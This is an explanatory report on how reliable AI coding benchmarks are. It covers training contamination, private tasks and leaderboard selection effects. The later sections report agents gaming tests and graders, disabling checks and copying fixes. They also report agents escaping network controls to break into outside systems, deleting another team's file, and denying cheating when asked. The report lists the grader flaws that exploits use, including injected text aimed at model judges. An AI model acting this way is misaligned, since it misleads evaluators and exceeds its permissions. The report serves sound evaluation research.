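The most direct test is to ask a model for text that it could know only from training. In February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, reference solution and tests. It had up to 15 turns and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained, and another judge checked in the strongest cases that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

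All three models reproduced the reference solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the identifier of a Django task, which isn't enough to work out the fault or the fix. It described a fault in the pattern that checks usernames and wrote out the fix, including the correct line numbers.

The published example for Claude Opus 4.5 is less conclusive. The model reproduced a comment from Astropy word for word, along with the code beneath it. But those lines were in Astropy before the fix, which deleted them. The match proves that the file was in the model's training data, but not that the model had memorized the fix. An agent working on the task could also read the same lines.

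A long, exact quotation is good proof of exposure because a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. Not getting a quotation proves little, since different questions might have worked. OpenAI didn't report what share of the tasks each model could reproduce, so we can't tell from the probe which of the three had seen the most.

Liang and colleagues do give rates for a simpler test, in which models saw only the code before each change and had to continue it. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some of these matches may have been good guesses, because, according to Deng and colleagues, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Running the same test on tasks the models couldn't have seen would have shown how often they guess correctly.

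Other methods rely on less direct signs. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) assumes that a model with a memorised solution will give the same answer in separate sessions. But a model may also repeat an answer because a small bug has only one sensible fix. Some methods check the probability a model assigns to the benchmark's text, but most companies don't reveal those probabilities.

*SWE Atlas* compared the lines added in passing solutions with those added in the reference solutions. The average overlap was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4, where 1 would mean identical lines. This is evidence against word-for-word copying, but a model could have learned the idea of a fix in training and written its own version.

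### Why exposure doesn't tell us how many points it added

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The parameter appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning, described as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", meaning versions of Django. But the model could have learned this from Django's release notes without being trained on the benchmark.

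The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified. If GPT-5.2 solved them all from memory and would otherwise have failed them all, memory added 6.2 percentage points to its score. The real effect could be smaller, because some successes may have been lucky guesses, or larger, because memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks, where a success doesn't look suspicious.

The number of points that exposure adds depends on two things:

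points added = share of tasks seen × (success rate on those tasks − success rate on the same tasks if unseen)

Suppose a model has seen 60% of a benchmark's tasks and solves 85% of those. Exposure added 6 points to its overall score if it would otherwise have solved 75% of them, and nothing if it would have solved 85% anyway. A probe like OpenAI's can help estimate the share of tasks seen, but not how the model would have done without seeing them.

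*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) directly measures how seeing the answers in training affects a model's results. Singh made 2,048 artificial programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on a private fact that no model could work out. Singh then trained two versions of the same model on the answers to different halves of the tasks, and compared results on each task with and without exposure.

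Exposure to the answers in training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points in the four combinations of model and programming language. Without it, the models scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Even after each answer had appeared 64 times in the training data, the best result was 36%, so a model can be trained on an answer many times and still fail to give it. Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain. These numbers don't apply to SWE-bench, where a model can often work out the answer, but the experiment shows that exposure and its effect on the score need to be measured separately.

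### Comparing tasks that resemble the training data with tasks that don't

Riddell and colleagues had earlier tried to measure the effect on real benchmarks. They used open models whose training data anyone can search, and ranked the problems in each benchmark by how closely their solutions resembled code in that data. StarCoderBase, a model trained on the Stack, solved 72% of the MBPP problems in the most similar tenth and 22% of those in the least similar tenth.

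That 50-point gap isn't the amount that contamination added to the score, because it compares the two extremes, and common programs may also be easier to write. The researchers also looked at the 104 of 500 MBPP problems with a perfect match in the Stack. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of these and 33.8% of the rest. The 104 problems weren't unusually easy, since CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile, solved only 11.5% of them, compared with 19.6% of all 500. The Pile contained only two of the 104 solutions.

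StarCoderBase scored 41.6% overall. If it would have solved 33.8% of the 104 problems without having seen matching code, seeing that code added about 8 points to its score. The gain may be larger, since CodeGen-NL's results suggest those problems were harder than average. But the gain also includes the legitimate benefit of reading ordinary code that happened to resemble a solution.

The same check doesn't work for HumanEval. Of the 31 problems with a match in the Stack, 16 also had one in the Pile, so CodeGen-NL had been trained on about half of them too. The bigger obstacle today is that the companies behind leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't repeat the search.

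*BenchChecker* (2026) instead removed tasks that its software flagged as contaminated and recalculated the leaderboard scores. The top ten submissions to SWE-bench Verified lost up to 11.8% of their scores, which would reduce a score of 75% to about 66%. On tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours, all ten lost more than 20%, though there are only about 40 such tasks. These drops don't measure the effect of exposure either, because the flagged tasks may have been easier than average, and removing easier tasks would lower the scores even of models that weren't trained on them.

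### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

A model can't remember a task that first appeared after its training ended. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) records the release date of each coding problem so that evaluators can compare a model's scores on older and newer problems. According to Jarmak, some model families did much worse on problems released after their training cutoffs.

A drop in a model's scores at its training cutoff is stronger evidence that it saw the earlier answers than a general decline is, because there is no reason for problems to become harder on the day a particular company stops collecting data. The evidence is stronger still if models with different cutoffs each show a drop at their own cutoff. But companies often state a cutoff without saying whether later stages of training used newer material.

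Some researchers think contamination has little effect on SWE-bench. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites SWE-bench's creators, who found no relation between a task's difficulty and the date of its fix. But that finding was about models from 2023. Every task in the benchmark predates the training of a 2025 model, so comparing tasks by date can't reveal how exposure affects that model's score.

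Comparisons with other benchmarks avoid this problem, but the tasks differ. Prathifkumar and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet only the text of an issue and asked which files to change. The model named all of them for 63% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent GitHub issues, it did so for 19% of tasks from January 2025 and 8% of those from September.

Much of that gap may come from the measure, because naming every file is harder when a fix changes several, and the average SWE-bench fix changes fewer than two. When the model had to name only one correct file, the gap shrank to 71% on SWE-bench against 39% on the January tasks. When it also received a list of the project's files, it scored 82% on both. Without the list, its remaining advantage on SWE-bench could come from remembering the tasks or from knowing the projects better, and this experiment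 doesn't show which.

### Disguising old tasks

Evaluators can also change the parts of a task that a model might recognise while keeping its difficulty roughly the same. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered code within files and rewrote the code around the bug without changing its behaviour. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The agent worked on the disguised project, and software translated its changes back so that the original tests could grade them.

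With all the disguises applied, GPT-5.1's score fell from 44.6% to 36.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest fall, 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. Renaming alone lowered the three other models' scores by 6 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered scores by at most 2 points.

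This suggests that much of the advantage came from knowing the projects rather than recognising the issues. In one Django task, an agent working with the original names found the faulty code quickly and finished in 37 actions. With the disguise, it took 217 actions but submitted the same patch.

The new names may also have made the code harder to understand, even for a programmer who had never seen the project, because "ledger" is a misleading word for a database query. Chen and colleagues checked for this by disguising 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced the number of tasks it solved by about a quarter. The same proportional drop on the newer tasks would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. Given this result, added difficulty is unlikely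 to explain the whole fall on SWE-bench Verified, but it may explain part of it.

Another approach is to write new tasks of the same kind. Jarmak describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues wrote a new version of a well-known set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new version, but many of the leading models scored about the same. Scores tended to drop more for models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word, but the correlation was only 0.36, so a model's ability to recite a benchmark doesn't reliably predict how much its score is inflated.

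### The same models on public and private code

SWE-bench Pro makes it possible to compare the same models on public open-source tasks and on private ones from startups. Deng and colleagues reported these results in 2025:

| Model | Public tasks (731) | Private tasks (276) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points |
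| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 points |

Every model did worse on the private tasks, as we would expect if memory had helped with the public ones. But Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of working in company codebases, and there are good reasons to think this explains much of it.

The models were released before the benchmark, so they could have seen the original fixes in the open-source projects but not the benchmark itself. OpenAI's later probe found much rarer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Recall could explain all of GPT-5's gap only if it had determined the outcome on about a tenth of the public tasks.

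GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.1 on the public tasks but trailed it on the private ones, so its score dropped further. The private tasks could still simply be harder, although we might then expect both scores to fall by similar proportions. Each model's drop has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the difference between the two drops could easily be chance. Models may also differ in how well they handle unfamiliar company code.

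A single comparison can't separate the effects of difficulty and contamination, but repeating it with later models can help. If a new model gained 50 points on the public tasks and only 30 on the private ones, a constant difference in difficulty wouldn't easily explain the extra 20. Deng and colleagues kept their held-out tasks for this kind of check. Those tasks come from other open-source projects, so models may have seen the original fixes, but the tasks resemble the public ones more closely than the startups' code does.

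An even better design is to write one collection of tasks and publish a random half. The two halves would be equally difficult on average, so a gap that appeared after publication would be good evidence of contamination. The halves have to be large, because even with 500 tasks in each and scores around 50%, chance alone could produce a gap of 6 points.

### Keeping tasks out of training data

The easiest defence is a marker string, also called a canary string, which is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in every file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. Makers can also protect the files with a password. Neither measure removes the original fix from GitHub, and a marker string doesn't work if someone copies a task without it or a developer doesn't search for it.

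Filtering by matching text has similar limits. Riddell and colleagues found matches in the Stack even though its makers had already filtered it for HumanEval and MBPP. SWE-bench Pro's makers took its public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which impose conditions on reuse, hoping to deter companies from training on them. But Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, a note beside its SWE-bench Pro score said that "labs have noted evidence of memorization".

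Collecting new tasks works better, as long as evaluators test each model only on tasks first made public after the model's training cutoff. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live collect GitHub issues, and LiveCodeBench collects shorter coding problems. Jarmak reports that systems scored much lower on SWE-bench-Live than on the fixed benchmark, although different projects and harder issues could also explain the drop.

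The difficulty of new tasks can vary a lot between batches. Given the issue and a list of files, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named every file that needed changing for 44% of SWE-rebench's January 2025 tasks and for 22% of its September tasks. The model's training data ended in November 2024, so contamination can't explain why it did better in January. If two companies had tested similar models, one on the January tasks and the other on the September tasks, the first model would have looked far better.

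Testing both models on the same tasks solves this, but the tasks must be newer than both training cutoffs, which may leave very few. The September batch had only 50 tasks. Merging batches gives more precise scores but may include tasks from before one model's cutoff. Each batch also stays fresh for only a short time, because later models can train on it.

Privately written tasks avoid the problem of public fixes. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, Pigott used newly written tasks and checked them for similarity to 93 public benchmark datasets. OpenAI also recommends writing tasks privately, and gives GDPval as an example. The main drawback is the expert time required, which keeps such benchmarks small.

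Private tasks can also leak through use. To test a commercial model, evaluators usually have to send the tasks to the company's servers and trust the company not to train on them. Developers who test on a private set many times can adapt their agents to it without reading the tasks. Jarmak therefore considers the measurement to include records of who has had access to a private set and how often they have used it.

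### Secret tasks are hard to check

A third party can reduce leakage by keeping the tasks private, running every model itself and publishing only the scores. This also stops companies from grading their own models. But readers then have to trust tasks and tests they can't check. OpenAI could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro because anyone can read them. Its audit of SWE-bench Pro didn't cover the other 1,134 tasks, which aren't public and may have similar faults.

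Companies' internal benchmarks are even harder to trust, because the company that sells the model also writes the test. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra notes that in the announcement OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models and no information about how it had built or checked the benchmark. The tasks may be free of contamination, but outsiders can't tell whether the tests are any good.

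Makers can let outsiders check the tasks without publishing them all. They can release a random sample, show the full set to auditors who agree to keep it secret, or publish old tasks when they replace them. A small sample gives only limited reassurance. If an audit of 24 randomly chosen tasks found no faults, as many as 12% of the tasks in the full set could still be faulty. A larger sample would be more convincing but would leave fewer tasks secret.

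## Can an agent get a high score without doing the task?

An agent can look up the answers or interfere with the grader during the test, even if the tasks were kept out of the model's training data. Agents that can run programs and search the web have many opportunities to do this, and some do it without being asked.

### Mistakes and exploits

An agent can get a high score by a route that the task's makers didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. This differs from a weak test accidentally passing a wrong patch that was a real attempt at the fix. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, published examples of reward hacking from its own evaluations in December 2025. In one task, OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a program that stopped with an error when a built-in check found overlapping data. The issue suggested removing the duplicates, but the model disabled the check,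 and the tests passed. In another, GPT-4o had to take down a server by exploiting a particular known vulnerability, but it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding.

Exploits can distort a score far more than accidental grading errors do. The grader in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct work and 15% of incorrect work, so an agent that solves 30% of the tasks will score 37.5%. If the agent finds an exploit that makes all its incorrect work pass, it will score 97%. Measuring the grader's error rate on other agents' work wouldn't reveal this.

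NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* counts a shortcut as cheating if it goes against what the evaluator intended, even if the instructions didn't forbid it. The model may have had no reason to think the shortcut was forbidden, but its score is still misleading and puts models that stick to the intended task at a disadvantage. CAISI divides cheating into grader gaming, as in the two examples above, and solution contamination, in which the agent finds the answer during the test. Unlike contamination in training, solution contamination can happen with a task that is newer than the model.

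### Why training can teach exploitation

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the model based only on those scores, so that whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard programming task. Two solve it, six copy the values that the tests expect into the program, and the rest fail. If all eight pass the tests, training will reinforce the shortcut three times as often as the real solution. On a task that the model can't solve, training reinforces only the shortcut. The model may then use similar shortcuts in evaluations that have similar flaws, even if it has never seen their tasks.

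Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested for cheating with altered benchmarks that no agent could pass honestly, because the tests contradicted the instructions. According to NIST, some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later found no clear link between capability and the rate of cheating. All five models in its July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, tried to cheat on hacking tasks. AISI concludes that the way developers train a model has a large influence on cheating. Five models are too few to settle the matter, but if training can teach models to cheat, it can probably also reduce cheating.

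### How often does it happen?

Early reports mostly described individual cases. In 2025, METR saw models change tests or scoring code during its evaluations, or obtain the answers the grader used to check their work. One model replaced the grader with one that accepted every submission.

CAISI then searched its old evaluation records systematically. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with one attempt at each, o4-mini passed five by writing code that satisfied the tests but wouldn't have fixed the issue. o3 passed two after looking up a later version of the project in which the developers had fixed the bug. On Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, GPT-5 found the secret string in published solutions three times and o3 once. These cases change a score by about a percentage point on SWE-bench Verified, and perhaps by several on a benchmark as small as Cybench.

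Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one part of the review tried at least once to guess a Cybench string without solving the puzzle, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited the tests in eight tasks, which had no effect because the benchmark restores its test files before grading. A benchmark can therefore have few successful cheats even if models often try, because its makers closed the obvious loopholes.

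*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports much higher figures from a test of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but only 26.1% without cheating, so about 15% of all runs passed by cheating. The paper gives the rate CAISI found on Cybench as 0.3%. Newer models could explain part of the gap, because CAISI analysed records of mostly older models and found successful web searches only among the more capable ones.

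The security company Gray Swan launched the widest comparison so far, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It gives the percentage of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between the best and worst models.

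Gray Swan's percentages include tampering with the scoring, but also reaching a goal in a way that undermines it or crossing a boundary, so they don't measure what share of a model's benchmark passes are fake. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using. That is bad behaviour in an employee's assistant, but nothing like it could happen in most SWE-bench tasks.

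The cheating rate also depends on which scenarios are chosen. A model that always cheats in five of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would have a rate of 20%, the same as a model that cheats one time in five in every scenario. If those five scenarios were replaced with easier ones, the first model's rate could drop to zero while the second's stayed at 20%. Agents may also cheat more when a task is very hard or impossible. A configuration mistake once made one of AISI's hacking tasks impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

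Instructions also affect how often models cheat. When Kouremetis told the models to solve the challenges legitimately, and then added a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating meant failure, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the evaluation's software. Four models cheated more with a warning than without, but each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions, so some of those increases may be due to chance.

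### An audit of ten benchmarks

Cheating rates depend on what a model tries, but evaluators can also test how much cheating a benchmark would allow. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated auditor for this, called BenchJack. It uses a coding agent, Claude Code, to map the places where the grader handles anything that the tested agent controls. It then searches those places for flaws and tries to build a working exploit that scores as high as possible without doing any of the tasks. BenchJack has to run the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

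BenchJack looks for eight kinds of design error:

- The agent and the grader share a computer, or even a running program, so the agent's changes can affect the grading.
- The answers are somewhere the agent can reach, such as a file or a public website.
- The grader runs material from the agent as if it were part of the grader's own software.
- A model judge reads the agent's work with no protection against text that tells it to give a high grade.
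- The grader looks for certain words, and any answer containing them passes.
- The grader checks a condition that is easier to meet than the task.
- The grader accepts a report, such as a list of test results, that the agent's code could have altered.
- The agent has powers it doesn't need, such as full control of the machine or unrestricted internet access.

In May 2026, BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how exploitable a benchmark is. One flaw in the shared grading software can matter more than dozens in separate tasks. For example, SWE-bench Verified restores its own test files before grading, but it keeps other files that a patch adds and takes the test results from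 the same environment, so a patch can falsify the results for nearly all 500 tasks.

The audit shows that such exploits are possible, but it isn't evidence that companies' published scores came from them. BenchJack set out to cheat and studied each benchmark's grading software first, whereas CAISI found that ordinary agents seldom succeeded in cheating. However, Wang and colleagues cite a case where a published score did include copied answers. IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the developers' fixes from the project's history, which the benchmark had left in the environment. The model might have solved some of those tasks anyway.

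Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair each benchmark. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked again. The exploitable share of tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Three rounds of attack and repair brought it below 10% on those four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, though a better attacker might find exploits that BenchJack missed. A repair could also make a grader reject honest work, which the share of exploitable tasks doesn't measure.

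SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still easy to exploit after the first repair. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to basic design choices, such as letting the agent and the grader share an environment, which small code fixes can't undo. They turned their findings into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark makers. Its seven groups of questions cover isolation, handling of the agent's output, model judges, scoring, evaluation logic, permissions, and whether the makers attacked their own benchmark before releasing it.

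### Separating the work, the tests and the verdict

Grading a program, unlike marking a multiple-choice test, usually requires running it, and a running program can interfere with its environment. Many benchmarks now run the tests in a fresh container, but they still accept the results that come out of the container.

SplitBench, which Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, presented in November, keeps the verdict outside that container. One of its tasks asks the agent to extend a small programming language so that it can take every second letter of a text. Given "abcdef", the language should return "ace". Grading takes place in stages:

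1. The agent works in its own environment. When it stops, SplitBench copies only the files it changed in the folders meant for its work.
2. SplitBench adds those files to a clean copy of the original project and runs the result on the test inputs, such as "abcdef". This environment has no network connection and doesn't contain the expected answers.
3. A separate program, the Oracle, receives the outputs and compares them with the expected answers, which only it holds.

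If the agent's code takes over the test environment and reports that every test passed, the report has no effect, because the Oracle needs the value "ace", not a claim of success. Each group of tests also runs in a new environment, so one group can't leave anything behind for the next.

Houlamy and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 agents to convert existing benchmarks to this system, typically for about $10 per task. They converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Many of the other 22 required something other than a set of files, such as a running service, or had a speed target. When ordinary agents attempted the converted tasks, the new and original graders agreed on 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had wrongly counted crashed tests as passes. In another twelve, the agent had changed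 or added test files, which SplitBench ignores.

The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is limited evidence that its grading is secure, because the researchers admitted a conversion only if it rejected all the attacks written for it.

In a later and better test, Claude Opus 5.5 was told to get a pass on each task without solving it. In the worst case, it could read all the grading code but not the expected answers. It completed 168 attempts, and SplitBench rejected 126 (75%). Of the 42 that passed, 33 exploited weak tests in the original tasks. In one, for example, the task is to count the tokens in a dataset, and the test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. Claude submitted a file containing every number below ten million. Five more passes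 relied on answers that were already public, three faked the required feature, and one was due to a conversion error. None came from a flaw in SplitBench itself.

For comparison, the researchers ran the attacker against the original graders, and 71 of the 96 completed attempts passed. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it regraded them. The model's safety restrictions stopped another 264 attempts, so the 96 may be unrepresentative.

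SplitBench also has gaps. For 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, it accepts the reported results of tests that check whether old features work. An agent can't pass by falsifying those results alone, but it could hide that it had broken something. The Oracle checks only outputs, so it can't distinguish an agent that wrote the requested feature from one that got the same outputs another way. The design also relies on the agent staying inside its container. The researchers told the attacker not to try to break out, but other agents have done so. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal hacking evaluations got past their network controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, while looking for material about their tasks.

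### Reading the transcripts

A transcript may show cheating that the grader can't detect. Transcripts are long, and cheating can be rare enough that reading a few at random will miss it, so evaluators increasingly use models to search them. In CAISI's tool, three models review each transcript, rate their confidence that it contains cheating, and point to the relevant messages. The published results count cases with an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10, and people checked every apparent success. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the models reviewed transcripts more reliably when they were also given the intended solution.

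People need to check a reviewer's results because most runs are honest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and the reviewer catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs. It will flag 18 runs with cheating and about 20 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged runs will be honest. It will also miss two runs with cheating, and people won't find those by checking only the flagged runs. To estimate how many it misses, evaluators have to test it on known examples, as AISI did, or read some of the transcripts it cleared. AISI still calls its rates lower bounds.

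Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't help much. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

Evaluators disagree about whether a reviewer's findings should change the score automatically. CAISI suggests that, where rule-breaking is common, a model judge could check each run and mark violations as failures. Houlamy and colleagues want a person to decide, because the agent writes much of its own transcript and could mislead the judge. Their concern is reasonable, since an automatic penalty would again depend on a grader the agent can influence. But a person can't read thousands of transcripts, so a workable compromise is to use the model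 to select which ones a person reads.

### How to score runs that cheated

Once evaluators have found the runs in which an agent cheated, they can count those runs as successes, exclude them or count them as failures. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. Agent A solves 50 honestly, fails 30 and passes 20 by cheating. Agent B solves 58 honestly, fails 40 and passes 2 by cheating.

| Treatment of runs that cheated | Agent A | Agent B |
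|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 70% | 60% |
| Exclude | 62.5% (50 of 80) | 59.2% (58 of 98) |
| Count as failures | 50% | 58% |

Agent A wins under the first two rules and loses under the third. Without cheating, it would have solved between 50 and 70 tasks, depending on how many of the 20 it could have done honestly.

Excluding the runs assumes that the agent would have done as well on those 20 tasks as on the other 80. That is unlikely if it cheats mainly when a task is hard. Say half of the 100 tasks are easy, and Agent A solved 45 of those and failed five. On the hard half it solved five, failed 25 and cheated on 20. It solved five of the 30 hard tasks it attempted honestly, so it would probably have solved three or four of the other 20, for a score of about 53%. Excluding those 20 raises its score to 62.5% because all of them are hard.

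Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants the work done, because a model that cheats hasn't done it. It works less well for judging how dangerous a model could be, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task. It can also be unfair if the instructions didn't rule out the shortcut. CAISI recommends stating every rule that evaluators mean to enforce, discarding runs in which the model cheated if they are rare, and considering counting them as failures if they are common. Whichever rule evaluators use for the main score, they can report honest passes, failures and cheated runs separately so that readers can apply a different rule.

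If an attempt to cheat fails, evaluators can grade the rest of the work normally and still record the attempt. For example, o4-mini edited tests in some SWE-bench Verified runs, but the benchmark then restored the tests, so any pass in those runs depended on the rest of the patch.

In June 2026, METR reported a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol that depended heavily on how it scored cheating. METR (2026) tested the model on software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding it gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers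 none of the three estimates robust. To judge whether the model was far ahead of others, it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

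## How do developers' choices about what to run and report inflate scores?

METR published all three of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company launching a model also has many results, from testing many versions under many settings, but it normally publishes one score per benchmark. If it chooses the highest, that score will be too high on average, even if the grader made no mistakes and no agent cheated.

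### Picking the best of several versions

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which would solve 70% of tasks in the long run. It tests every version on a benchmark where the standard error, the typical error due to chance, is 2 points, and publishes the highest score. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. The developer will therefore publish a score of about 73%, which is 3 points above the long-run score of every version.

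| Versions tested | Average excess, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points |

The errors usually aren't fully independent, because all the versions attempt the same tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain easy tasks, every version's score rises, and the developer gains nothing by choosing among them. If half of the variance is shared, the excess for ten versions falls from 3.1 points to 2.2.

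In practice some versions are also better than others. Suppose their true success rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest scorer of the ten will score 73.4% on average, but its true rate will average only 70.7%. The developer is right to release that version, but its score overstates its ability by almost 3 points. To get a fair score, the developer has to test the chosen version again, preferably on new tasks, and publish only the second result.

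### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection on the voting website Chatbot Arena. Companies could test unreleased models there under anonymous labels, see the ratings, and publish only the one they liked. The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Meta's appeared just before it launched its Llama 4 models. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company that tested 27 versions then made one public, which ranked second. The researchers found no private models from academic labs.

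To see how much a company could gain by submitting more than one entry, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the higher of two ratings benefits from that noise.

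Estimates of how much private testing raises a model's score vary widely. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's share of wins against an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest far larger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily.

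If the best of 50 equal models gains 11 points, the table above implies that each rating has a standard error of about 5 points. But the two identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With ratings that imprecise, the best of 27 equal models would gain about 22 points. So luck alone probably adds 10 to 20 points, depending on the number of votes. That is much less than 100, but the experiment with identical copies suggests it could be enough for a model to overtake several others.

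A larger gain requires versions that really differ. LMArena considers choosing among them legitimate, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the version that voters like best may not be the best for other purposes, or the one that the public gets. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard.

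In May 2025, LMArena (2025) began marking a released model as "provisional" if its company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The mark stayed until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. By April 2026, under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), every model that a company had tested anonymously before release got a similar mark. A company that offers a model on the site before its official release must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

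However, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still lets companies test several versions and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time, and to publish every private score permanently. Fresh votes also remove the luck completely only if Arena stops counting the old ones, and the policy doesn't specify whether it does. If Arena combined 3,000 votes that had an 11-point excess with 2,000 fresh ones, more than 6 points of the excess would remain.

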